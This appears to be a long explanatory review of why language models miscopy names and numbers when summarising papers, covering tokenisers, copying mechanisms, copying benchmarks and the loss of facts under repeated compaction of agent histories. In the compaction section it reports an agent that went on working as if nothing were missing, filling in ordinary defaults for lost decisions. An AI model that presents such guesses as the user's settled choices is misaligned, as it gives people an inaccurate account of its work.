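Models handle gene symbols more easily than database codes because the symbols carry some meaning. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) trained models to match terms with their identifiers. The model trained on gene symbols could correctly match some pairs it had never seen, while those trained on arbitrary codes could not. However, a guessed symbol is likely to look plausible even when it is wrong.

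Drug names have a similar weakness. The World Health Organization standardises many of their endings, such as "-cillin" for penicillin-type antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *What's in a Name?* that models often treated an invented drug, "dimicillin", as a real antibiotic and sometimes attributed the properties of one drug to another with the same ending. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) covers Olmo 3, a small open model included in *What's in a Name?*. It reports that the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs and appeared to rely mainly on the ending for another 12% to 18%.

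This shortcut matters less in a summary than when a model answers from memory, because the source supplies the facts about the drug. But a model that relies only on the shortcut would be unlikely to detect the error if a summary replaced ampicillin with amoxicillin.

Models also have trouble noticing when a chemical name is wrong. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, gave models a common drug name and a SMILES string, which writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, and asked whether the two matched. When the name belonged to a structurally similar molecule, the models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the mismatches. All the models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better. The benchmark excluded salts, so it didn't test how well models distinguish a drug from its salt forms.

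### How tokenisers split names

A tokeniser divides text into tokens. It usually builds its vocabulary from frequent strings of characters, so common words tend to stay whole while rare technical names break into pieces. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Materials Tokenization* (2025) gives the example of germanium, which such a tokeniser may split into pieces that include "german".

Developers can reduce the splitting by adding technical vocabulary. *ChEmbed* (2025), a search system for chemistry papers, added 900 tokens learned largely from systematic chemical names to the tokeniser of a version of BERT, Google's general-purpose language model. That tokeniser converts all text to lower case, so CO and Co are identical by the time they reach the model. The tokenisers of current chat models generally preserve case.

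Different models split identifiers that mix letters and digits into different tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) compares 14 tokenisers. GPT-4o's can keep up to three digits together, while Qwen-3's makes every digit a separate token. The "790" in T790M may therefore be one token for GPT-4o but is three for Qwen-3. Some tokenisers also lose information. XGLM's turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so a model that uses it can't tell Ca²⁺ from Ca2⁺.

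Splitting a name gives a model more places to make a mistake within it, but none of these three works tests whether splitting leads to wrong names in summaries. It can't be the whole explanation, since swapping fructose for sucrose looks more like confusing related substances than misspelling a name.

### Brand and generic drug names

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues replaced generic drug names with brand names in medical exam questions. Physicians removed any questions that the replacement had made inaccurate or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet when asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time, so not knowing the names was not the main cause. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the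 models had memorised some of the original questions, because much of the test material also appeared in public training data.

The models date from 2024 and were answering questions rather than summarising. The result is still relevant to summaries that another model will read, because a name change that doesn't matter to a pharmacist may affect that model. Changing a chemical name can have the same effect. In Saadi and Wang's tests, Qwen2-72B gave the correct medical use for 43.5% of drugs when given their common names, but only 9.5% when given their systematic names.

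Models adapt drug names to their audience. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the names that models used when they recommended mental health treatments. Among answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine, 33% of those for patients and 8% of those for clinicians used only the brand name, Vyvanse. For sertraline, the figures were 2% and 0.1%. The comparison covers only three drugs, but it suggests that a model asked for a lay summary could change some drug names without being told to.

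Replacing a generic name with a brand name can also add a claim. Gallifant and colleagues began with 2,271 generic drugs and 6,961 brands, about three brands for each drug. If a paper mentions only sertraline, a summary that uses "Zoloft" names a product the trial may not have used. Replacing a brand name with a generic one is safer, but it can hide a difference in formulation, such as slow release.

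### When to replace a name

Replacing a name can help the reader. A reader who searches for SEPT2 may miss recent work on SEPTIN2, and some old symbols are misleading. For example, the HGNC renamed IGJ to JCHAIN because the old symbol suggested that the gene encoded an antibody, when it encodes a peptide that links antibodies together.

When a summary replaces a name, giving both versions avoids losing information, as in "SEPTIN2 (SEPT2 in the paper)" or "sertraline (Zoloft)". If a symbol is ambiguous, a database identifier is even better. *GeneReL*, a system that extracts relationships between plant genes from papers, makes use of papers that already give a gene's symbol followed by its unique code, as in "FLC (AT5G10140)". *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier and Platt, 2025) recommends that authors routinely pair terms with identifiers, because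 models link terms correctly more often when they have seen the identifiers in use.

The new name or identifier should come from a database, because models often get them wrong from memory. Ma and colleagues repaired all 13 faulty drug records automatically by searching ChEMBL for the drug's name. Of these repairs, 12 passed a spot check and the other went to a human reviewer. *An Endothelial Address for the Sphingosine 1-Phosphate Axis*, a cancer study, looked up each gene symbol first among the HGNC's current symbols, then among previous ones and finally among aliases, stopping at the first match and flagging any symbol that matched more than one gene. It found a current symbol for 18,999 of 19,005 entries.

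Looking up a gene name can return the wrong gene. DEC1 is the previous symbol of DELEC1 but also an alias of a different gene, BHLHE40. A lookup that stops at previous symbols would return DELEC1 even if the paper was about BHLHE40. A reader can still catch the mistake if the summary also keeps the name used in the paper.

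## Why does a model miscopy a value it has in front of it?

A language model has no copy command, so it generates even a copied value one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and normally writes the one with the highest score. The right token isn't guaranteed the highest score just because it appears in the source, so the model can make an error at any token in the value.

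### The source margin

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measure how close a model is to miscopying a token. Their source margin is the score of the source's next token minus the highest score of any other token. The model copies the source when the margin is positive and writes something else when it is negative.

Suppose a model has written "EGFR-T790M with an IC50 of 2." and the source continues with 3. The scores below are invented.

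| Candidate | Score | Why it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2 | The source gives the IC50 as 2.3 nM |
| 5 | 11.6 | 2.5 is a familiar number, and the source gives the dose as 2.5 mg |
| 1 | 7.9 | Any digit is possible after a decimal point |

The correct value scores 11.2 and the wrong one scores 11.6, so the source margin is −0.4 and the model writes "2.5 nM". The unit fits both numbers equally well, and the rest of the sentence reads normally.

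A number's familiarity can affect whether a model copies it correctly, because some numbers are much more common than others in training text. *Benford's Curse* (2025) starts from the observation that numbers in real data tend to begin with a small digit, and traces wrong numbers in models' output to a bias towards certain digits.

Many systems also add some randomness when they choose a token, which makes a small positive margin unsafe. If only two tokens are in contention and the system samples them at their standard probabilities, the chance of writing the wrong one is

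1 / (1 + e^margin).

The chance of sampling the second-ranked token instead of the top-scoring one is 40% when the margin between their scores is 0.4, 0.7% when it is 5 and about 0.005% when it is 10. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Zhang and colleagues found that most correctly copied tokens had large margins, while errors had margins clustered around zero. As this would predict, randomness made little difference overall. The model copied 77.2% of passages from scientific papers exactly when it always wrote the top-scoring token, and about 76% with a moderate amount of randomness. Turning the randomness off is a common precaution, but on this evidence it would prevent few copying errors.

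The same competition between tokens can explain omissions. After "drug A lowered the marker", the words that lead to "by 0.37 mmol/L" compete with a full stop or a vague word such as "significantly". A model that writes the full stop hasn't miscopied anything, and this is often reasonable because a summary has to leave out most of the source. Simply raising the score of every token that comes next in the source wouldn't fix summaries, because the model would start reciting the paper.

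### Why numbers are fragile

As with names, a model has more chances to make a mistake when copying a number that is split into more tokens. Qwen gives each digit its own token, while GPT-4o groups up to three digits together. Newer versions of Llama moved from single digits to groups, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The number 0.4271, an example from *MoMaTune* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), takes six tokens when split digit by digit, including the zero and the decimal point.

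The invented passage about drug A has nine numbers, not counting the digits inside names such as T790M. They take 32 tokens digit by digit and about 23 in groups of up to three digits. If a model got each token right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in copying all nine would be

1 − 0.999^32 ≈ 3.2%, or 1 − 0.999^23 ≈ 2.3%.

The 99.9% figure is made up, and real errors are not independent, but the example shows how a small error rate per token adds up. It doesn't show that larger groups of digits are safer, because their error rate per token could be higher. A group of three digits has 999 possible wrong values, compared with nine for a single digit.

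Numbers also have little redundancy. The start of a word like "atorvastatin" helps the model finish it correctly, because almost only "tin" makes sense after "atorvasta", whereas any digit makes sense after "45.". *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares copying a list of long decimals to copying random bits, because a wrong digit does nothing to help the model return to the correct sequence.

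Ordinary training also does not single out the errors that matter most. Raising the first decimal of 0.4271 by one changes the value by 23.4%, while raising the fourth changes it by 0.0234%. Lyu and colleagues point out that the standard training objective does not account for this thousandfold difference, because it treats digits like any other tokens. They also found that, in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing the first decimal of such a number moved the representation of the record containing it only about twice as far as changing the fourth.

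Earlier research looked for the cause of wrong numbers in these internal representations. White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, tested eight summarisers built on BART, Pegasus, T5 and ProphetNet. Each has an encoder, which reads the source, and a decoder, which writes the summary. White trained small networks to recover quantities from the encoder's output, such as 0.103 from "10.3%". The encoders often did worse than BERT, which had no training in summarising, and a few did worse than random vectors on some tasks.

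White assumed, but didn't show, that poor representations of numbers lead to wrong numbers in summaries. The assumption is doubtful because copying a number doesn't require knowing how large it is, as when people copy telephone numbers.

### Copying by matching context

If a model can't paste, it needs a way to find the right place in the source. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made widely known. It is a type of attention head, a component that draws on earlier text. An induction head finds an earlier place that resembles what the model has just written, then raises the score of whatever came next there. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" comes up again, the head finds the earlier "w" and raises the score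 of "ax".

Small models depend heavily on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching them off in models predicting patterned sequences of tokens. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

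The mechanism works well when the preceding words occur only once in the source. It becomes unreliable when they occur several times with different continuations, which is normal in a results section. The passage about drug A has two IC50 values in nearly identical phrases:

| What the model has just written | Matching places in the source | Possible continuations |
|---|---|---|
| "with an IC50 of" | 2 | 2.3 or 45.1 |
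| "EGFR-T790M with an IC50 of" | 1 | 2.3 |
| "most potent against EGFR-L858R (IC50" | None that match in full | Unclear |

In the first row, the words nearest the value aren't enough to identify the right one. The model also has to use the mutation's name, and the two names differ by only a few characters. A paper that reports one drug's IC50 against ten mutants gives the model ten possible continuations.

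The last row comes from the flawed summary in the first section, which gave L858R the value for T790M. The summary had reworded the sentence, so no passage in the source matched it closely. Such rewording probably removes some of the context that would have led the model to the right value.

Feucht and colleagues found that some attention heads copy token by token, while others copy the meaning of a whole word or name. When the researchers disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and dropping the phrase "not without pleasure". The model could still copy lists of English words, but not lists of nonsense tokens. Two other models of similar size behaved much the same way, and the results for a fourth were less clear.

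Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient might read "canary" as "parrot". The swap of sucrose for fructose in a model-written query looks similar and may also come from copying by meaning, but nobody seems to have tested this. Exact digits probably depend more on token-by-token copying, since a general sense of the value only lets a model produce an approximation such as "about 45 nM".

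### Copying repetitive text

If models copy by matching context, repetitive text should be hard for them. Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus, in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. One task was to copy a string of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, using only two different symbols. The other was to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list. All the models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%.

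Wen and colleagues chose these inputs to be repetitive. The measurements came from simulated signals, such as the swing of a pendulum, that repeated the same two to ten values. To isolate the effect of repetition, they took a block of four to ten symbols, repeated it until the string was 1,000 symbols long, and then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. More flips mean fewer exact repeats. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied the strings more accurately when more symbols were flipped, whatever the block length.

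A model could avoid the problem by copying by position, so that the 40th symbol of the copy comes from the 40th symbol of the original. But the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string. The model has to look back about 50 symbols to copy a string of 50, and about 500 to copy a string of 500. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes how far apart two tokens are. With RoPE, a model can easily learn to look back a fixed distance, but not a distance that changes with every input.

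Wen and colleagues prove that a model with a single layer and this kind of encoding can't copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet, but that two layers are enough, even for much longer strings. Large models have many layers, so the obstacle seems to be what they learn in training rather than what they could represent. The small models the researchers trained and inspected used a mixture of position and context. The commercial models' doing the same is a conjecture, but it fits the way their accuracy falls with both length and repetition.

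One proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If the copy is on a new line, each symbol's original is a fixed number of columns away in the row above. Two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, one with 2D-RoPE and one with ordinary RoPE, were trained to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the 2D-RoPE version copied 92% of strings perfectly and the other copied none. The two scored similarly on common-sense questions. But the method would probably do little for summaries, because a value in a summary has no fixed position relative to the same value in the paper.

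In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to copy repetitive and random strings of between 30 and 3,000 lower-case letters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but often failed on long runs of the same letter. When the source was 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters. In other cases it stopped early or returned nothing.

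Stopping is the hard part of copying such a run, because the last few tokens look the same after 200 b's as after 300. Guo and colleagues prove that, for some position encodings and with limited numerical precision, one more repeated token does not change the model's next prediction once the run is long enough. A model that correctly writes the last b will therefore keep writing b's. The proof does not cover RoPE, but small RoPE models they trained also did badly on runs of a single letter.

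The near-perfect copying of random letters is more relevant to summaries, because papers don't contain 300 b's in a row. It suggests that these models seldom miscopy characters when the surrounding text makes clear which part of the source they have reached.

### CopyGen

Zhang and colleagues tested copying on more realistic material. Their benchmark has four tasks:

- extracting clauses from contracts and placing them in a structured format called JSON
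- quoting passages from biomedical papers, including descriptions of samples and statistical methods
- explaining a piece of code and then reproducing it
- copying random strings that look like encryption keys

They scored outputs by exact match, so a single wrong character counted as a failure. They also built CopyGen, a plug-in that controls copying while a model writes, and tested it on three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B).

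| Exact match (%) | Small models alone | Small models with CopyGen | DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 56.0 |
| Biomedical papers | 62.3 | 86.4 | 77.2 |
| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Random strings | 54.5 | 88.4 | 99.2 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 82.5 |

The errors were mainly of two types, drift and overrun. In drift, the model writes a wrong token in the middle of a passage. One model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" inside a random string, at a point where the source margin dipped just below zero. In an overrun, the model keeps copying after the passage should have ended. A model can also stop too early. When asked for a complete procedure for inserting genes into cells, one model stopped after the first sentence and left out the control cells.

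These scores reflect more than character errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99.2% of the random strings perfectly, although they are long and meaningless, so its 56% on contracts must have more to do with choosing the right clauses, ending them in the right place and formatting them. In the biomedical-paper task, the prompt gave the passage's opening words, but the model had to determine where the requested detail ended. Prompt wording also made a difference, with one rephrased prompt lowering Qwen3-8B's score on that task from 77.2% to 55.9%.

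Evidence from fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, supports the same conclusion. Without CopyGen, fine-tuning raised the small models' average to 91.3%, and their score on contracts from 13.7% to about 95%. Training on hundreds of examples teaches a model what kind of answer the benchmark requires. Adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned models raised the average to 95.2%.

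CopyGen leaves the model itself unchanged and works in three steps:

1. **Deciding when to copy.** The plug-in checks how many of the latest output tokens also appear as an unbroken run in the source. If there are at least five, a small trained network decides whether to start copying.
2. **Proposing a length.** Another small network estimates how many of the source's next tokens to copy.
3. **Checking the proposal.** The model scores the proposed tokens one by one. The plug-in adds a learned correction to each source margin and keeps the tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is not positive.

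The correction must raise the score of the source's token to prevent drift and lower it to prevent an overrun. Adding 1 to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three realistic tasks from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the learned correction raised it to 72.9%. Copying whole stretches at once also made the small models about 15 times faster on average.

CopyGen seems better suited to quotation than to summarising. In the biomedical task, the typical stretch it copied with Qwen3-8B was 140 tokens long, whereas "2.3" is about three. CopyGen also needs five matching tokens before a value to start copying, and a value in a reworded sentence will often not have them.

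### Copying long lists of numbers

Haque and colleagues tested number copying with a task that required no understanding. They gave 11 open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimals, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked for Python code containing every one.

With lists of 100 numbers, results varied widely between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied the whole list perfectly in every one of about 200 runs, which is roughly 560,000 digits without an error at 28 digits per number. Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, copied the list perfectly in 94.5% of its runs, while several much larger models never did. With 300 and 500 numbers, no model produced a perfect list in any run.

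Haque and colleagues note that if a model copies each number correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it copies N numbers correctly with probability q^N. Independent errors can't explain the collapse in accuracy as N grows. The smaller gpt-oss-20b was perfect in 99% of runs with 100 numbers, so independent errors would leave about 97% of runs perfect with 300 numbers (0.99³), but none were.

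Something else must go wrong in long outputs, because more than half of the runs with 500 numbers contained none of the expected values. The best runs contained about 260 to 270. Haque and colleagues think this may reflect a limit on output length or a tendency to stop early. The study is therefore good evidence that models fail to complete long lists, but it doesn't show that they often get individual digits wrong. The results at 100 numbers are more relevant to a summary with a dozen short values, and the best of them are very reassuring.

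### From copying tests to summaries

None of these studies measured source margins or copying errors while a model was summarising a paper. The tests mostly used long or repetitive strings, while a summary contains a few short values. Some studies also restricted reasoning, the working that many models write before they answer. Wen and colleagues turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini. Guo and colleagues turned it off for Qwen and DeepSeek but tried two settings each for Gemini and GPT-5.5. A model that reasons first can check a value before using it in the summary, but it may also miscopy the value into its reasoning.

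The copying errors that come with length probably matter little for ordinary summaries, because a three-token value gives a model few chances to make a mistake and is too short for it to lose its place. Strong models that can copy thousands of random letters almost perfectly should rarely turn 45.1 into 41.5 when nothing in the source resembles 41.5.

Ambiguity is more likely to carry over. If a model finds the value to copy by matching context, it should make most of its mistakes where a source has several values with the same unit in similar phrases, and it should usually substitute another value from the same source. This error, called misattribution, was the most common numerical error that Cao and colleagues found in summaries of company reports and that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in papers written by AI agents. Their findings support this explanation but don't prove it, because a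 model that misunderstood the source would make the same mistake. Current models can also look up a single fact among many similar ones in a long prompt almost perfectly, so similar phrases alone are not enough to cause these errors.

If this explanation is right, a summary that keeps "EGFR-T790M with an IC50 of 2.3 nM" together, as the source does, should be less likely to misattribute the value than one that rearranges the sentence around it. That would be easy to test by asking a model for both kinds of summary of the same papers and counting the misattributed values in each.

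## What is lost when many facts go into a short summary?

Even a model that made no copying errors would have to leave most values out of a short summary. A counting argument shows that part of this loss is unavoidable for any summariser, human or machine.

Suppose two papers are identical except that one reports an IC50 of 45.1 nM and the other 54.1 nM. If both are summarised as "drug A was much less potent against EGFR-L858R", a reader with only the summary cannot tell which value the source reported. Chai, Wang and colleagues point out in *KVMEM* (2026) that this holds for any difference between two sources that produce the same summary.

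To preserve a value, a summariser has to write a different summary for each value the source could have contained. A three-digit value such as 45.1 has 1,000 possibilities, so ten of them have 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible combinations. Telling these apart takes 30 digits, the same number needed to write out the ten values. Rewording can't shorten this unless the values follow a pattern.

A general statement contains much less information than a list of exact values. For example, "All ten IC50s were below 100 nM" covers ten values with one number. Ordinary words also contain less information than digits because they are more redundant.

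### Guessing which values will matter

Losing facts would do little harm if it were clear in advance which ones readers would need. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when this isn't clear. They study AI agents, whose working history eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. The agent then replaces the history with a summary and continues from that, a step called compaction.

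Tirmazi and colleagues treat the summary as a message from a sender who has read the source to a receiver who must answer a question the sender doesn't yet know. Mathematicians have already worked out how long such a message must be for many kinds of question, and Tirmazi and colleagues prove that a summary must be at least that long.

In one example, an agent has listed the software packages that a program depends on. A user may later ask whether any of them appear on some list of insecure packages. A summary from which this question can always be answered correctly needs about as much space as the full list. By the same reasoning, a summary that could be used to answer a question about any value in a paper would have to contain every value in some form.

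A freely written summary can take less space than one made of selected extracts. Tirmazi and colleagues construct a case with n items in which selection needs log₂ n times as much space, or ten times as much for 1,024 items. But the saving comes from a compact code with one bit per item, which is not a readable summary. The theory also covers only what is possible in principle, and a language model may do far worse.

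Summarisers have to guess which facts readers will need. A doctor reading about drug A may want the dose, a statistician the confidence interval and a chemist the second IC50. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes how coding agents lose important information after compaction and have to fetch it again. It concludes that a compacted history must also allow for work the user has not yet requested.

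Many common tests hide one fact in a long text and ask for it in similar words, which can make preserving facts in a summary look easier than it is. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that this is the easy case, and that compaction tends to discard details that nothing in the text marks as important. The second IC50 in a results table is often such a detail.

### Two thousand drug facts in 3,000 characters

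In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) measured how many values survive compaction. They generated artificial facts, each giving one correct value for how strongly a drug binds to its target, and counted an answer as right only if it matched that value exactly.

They first tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with all the facts in its prompt. It answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly with up to 7,000 facts, which nearly filled its context window. They also gave it 1,000 facts that differed only in details such as EGFR-L858R versus EGFR-T790M, and it never confused one with another. They asked only a few dozen questions per test, but repeated the main test five times with similar results. The older GPT-4o scored 0% with 3,000 facts.

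Zahn and Chana then had Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts, about 111,000 characters, into a summary of about 3,000 characters. Working from the summary, the model answered 40% of questions correctly. For the other 60% it said it didn't have the information, and it gave no wrong values.

The 40% is weak evidence because it rests on only 20 questions, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. It also looks too high. A 3,000-character summary has 1.5 characters per fact, and even a bare entry such as "42 17 Ki 47.3" (drug, target, type of measurement, value) takes 14 with a line break, so the summary had room for about 11% of the facts in that form. If it held 11%, the chance of at least eight right answers to 20 random questions would be below one in 1,000. The questions may have happened to favour facts that the summary kept, or the summary may have been longer than stated.

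The figure also conflicts with another of the paper's own results, a comparison of four models at milder compression, in which Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% at three of the four ratios:

| Compression | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 | Share of facts that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 2-fold | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 5-fold | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% | About 44% |
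| 10-fold | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% | About 22% |
| 20-fold | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | About 11% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, assumes the same 2,000 facts shortened from about 56 characters each to about 25, as in "DRG-0042 TGT-017 Ki 47.3". The scores move in steps of 5%, which suggests that each is based on 20 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

At 2-fold compression there was room for every fact, yet three of the models kept a quarter of them or less, and GPT-5.4 did better at 5-fold than at 2-fold. Lack of space can't explain this. More likely, the models replaced lists of values with general descriptions, or wrote much less than they were allowed. Claude Opus kept fairly close to the number of facts that would fit. Zahn and Chana conclude that the loss comes from the method and that better models won't fix it. This seems right for 20-fold compression,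 where most of the facts couldn't fit, but the gap between Opus and the others suggests that a better summariser can keep many more facts at 2-fold.

Two findings hold despite these doubts. Sonnet 4.5 could find the right value among thousands when it had the full text, so its failures after compaction came from the summary, not from difficulty reading many similar facts. At 20-fold compression, the four models together answered only about three of 80 questions correctly, which agrees with the arithmetic. The absence of wrong values is less certain. With none in 20, the true rate could still be as high as about 17%, and the four-model comparison doesn't separate wrong answers from admissions that the information was missing.

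Tirmazi and colleagues found a similar collapse when they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and used Anthropic's compaction service to summarise it. Even though the prompt explained that every later question would ask whether a given address was on the list, the model's error rate after summarisation was between 50.5% and 55.5% in three runs, no better than guessing. The error rate was 2% when the full list was still in the model's prompt.

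The summaries were under 2,000 characters long, although the prompt set no limit. They described the list in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages, genealogy sites and a good deal about Montreal. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item is in a list, would have been wrong about a third of the time in the same space. The model used even this small space poorly, though it had been told what the questions would be.

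### An external store for facts

Zahn and Chana want to replace compaction with a database, so they have an interest in showing that summaries fail. Their system stores each fact as a separate record containing a subject (such as a drug), a predicate (the property or relation recorded), a value and the fact's source. Each record has a key computed from its subject and predicate. When a user asks a question, a small model extracts the subject and predicate, the database returns the record with the matching key, and a larger model writes the answer.

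The store answered every question correctly with up to 10,000 facts. At 7,000 facts, each answer cost about $0.002, compared with $0.57 when the model reread the whole list. When questions were worded unusually, accuracy fell to 80%, because the small model sometimes produced a predicate that didn't match the stored one.

Comparing the store with a summary is rather one-sided, since the store doesn't compress anything. A standard search system that fetched similar passages from the original text also scored 100% at every size. It failed only on near-identical documents, where it ranked the right one first in 20% of cases.

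The artificial facts also suit the store unusually well, because each combination of subject and predicate has exactly one value. If three trials report different IC50s for the same drug and target, their records would share a key unless the predicate included the trial. Summarising poses the same problem of deciding how much context must stay with a number.

### Summaries of summaries

A long-running agent compacts its history into a summary many times, and each new summary builds on the last, much as when a person summarises a press release about a paper. Tirmazi and colleagues note that a later compaction can't recover anything that an earlier one discarded. How quickly errors grow with repeated compaction is still an open problem in their theory.

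Zahn and Chana tested repetition on a simulated project conversation containing 20 unusual decisions, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of 3. They summarised the conversation, added more work, summarised again and then did so a third time. The results are averages of five runs:

| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Decisions kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 9% | 0% |
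| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 1% | 53% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of repetition, because the summaries also became shorter. After three rounds, the original 23,000 characters had shrunk to about 740, or 37 per decision, and the summary had to cover the rest of the project too. A 740-character summary written in one step might have lost just as much.

More worryingly, the model then carried on as if nothing were missing, using ordinary defaults in place of the lost decisions. An omission from the summary became a wrong value in the later work. A reader could make the same mistake by assuming the usual dose when a summary leaves out an unusual one.

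Repeated rewriting can remove detail even when the aim isn't to shorten the text much. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time from its previous version. Other models could still use the notes to predict about as well as before whether a patient would return to hospital, but they became steadily worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details. *AgentMemBench* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that many questions can still be answered from summaries of summaries after compression of more than 96%, but that faithfulness falls as compression increases, particularly for numbers and dates.

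Going back to the source each time is the obvious remedy, but agents seldom do it because of the cost. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising an 800,000-token history into 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes per question. But at the same prices, summarising a single 15,000-token paper in 300 tokens costs about 17 cents, so there is little reason to summarise an earlier summary when the paper is available.

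### Do values vanish or change?

When a model shortens a text a lot, it is more likely to omit a value than to distort it. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had twelve recent models compact agents' histories to about 10% of their length. They adjusted each summary until it was close to the target length, which Zahn and Chana's test apparently did not do. A language model had already listed the information each agent needed to finish its task, about 28 items per task. It then checked the summaries for these items and judged that 69.1% had survived, 25.3% were missing and 5.6% were distorted. The researchers reviewed only some of these judgements, and the items included plans and instructions as well as facts.

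Some summaries distorted the source by presenting an unconfirmed idea as a settled conclusion. They left out the uncertainty while keeping the words, which matters for scientific text because dropping a confidence interval has a similar effect.

Before compaction, the agents had solved every task in three out of three attempts. Afterwards they solved 56.7% on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve summarisers. Chance probably accounts for part of the drop, since three successes don't guarantee a fourth. Late in the work, agents solved 86.1% of programming tasks but only 34.6% of web searches. A programming agent can reopen the files it has edited, but a search agent's findings exist only in its history. This is a good reason to give anyone who uses a summary access to the source.

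When models rewrite a document without having to shorten it, the stronger ones mostly change content instead of dropping it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, including crystallography and accounting. Each model made an edit and then reversed it in a fresh session. For example, it might split a ledger into a file for each type of expense and then merge the files. A perfect model would end up with the original document.

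After ten of these round trips, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. The scoring programs ignored harmless changes of form. Deletion caused most of the loss in weaker models, while errors in the content that remained caused most of it in the strongest. Because the method counts items before and after, it would treat an item as changed, not deleted, if a model had replaced it with an invented one.

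Most round trips left the document nearly intact, but a few each removed 10% or more of its score, and these accounted for about 80% of the total loss. The first few versions of a document are therefore a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip, 71.5% after ten and under 60% after fifty.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that deployed systems can add checks between steps. The models tested are several months old, and scores had been rising fast, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4. The percentages are weak evidence about how well a model summarises a single paper, which takes one step and involves no reversal.

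Readers may not notice either kind of loss. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that had passed through 100 retellings by AI models. They found the retold versions more polished and credible, although the factual information in them had degraded.

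## Do instructions to copy values exactly work?

The easiest remedy is a verbatim-preservation instruction, a line in the prompt telling the model to reproduce values or names exactly as written. It can't guarantee a correct copy, because the model still generates each value token by token, but it could plausibly make rounding and omission less common.

### What existing prompts say

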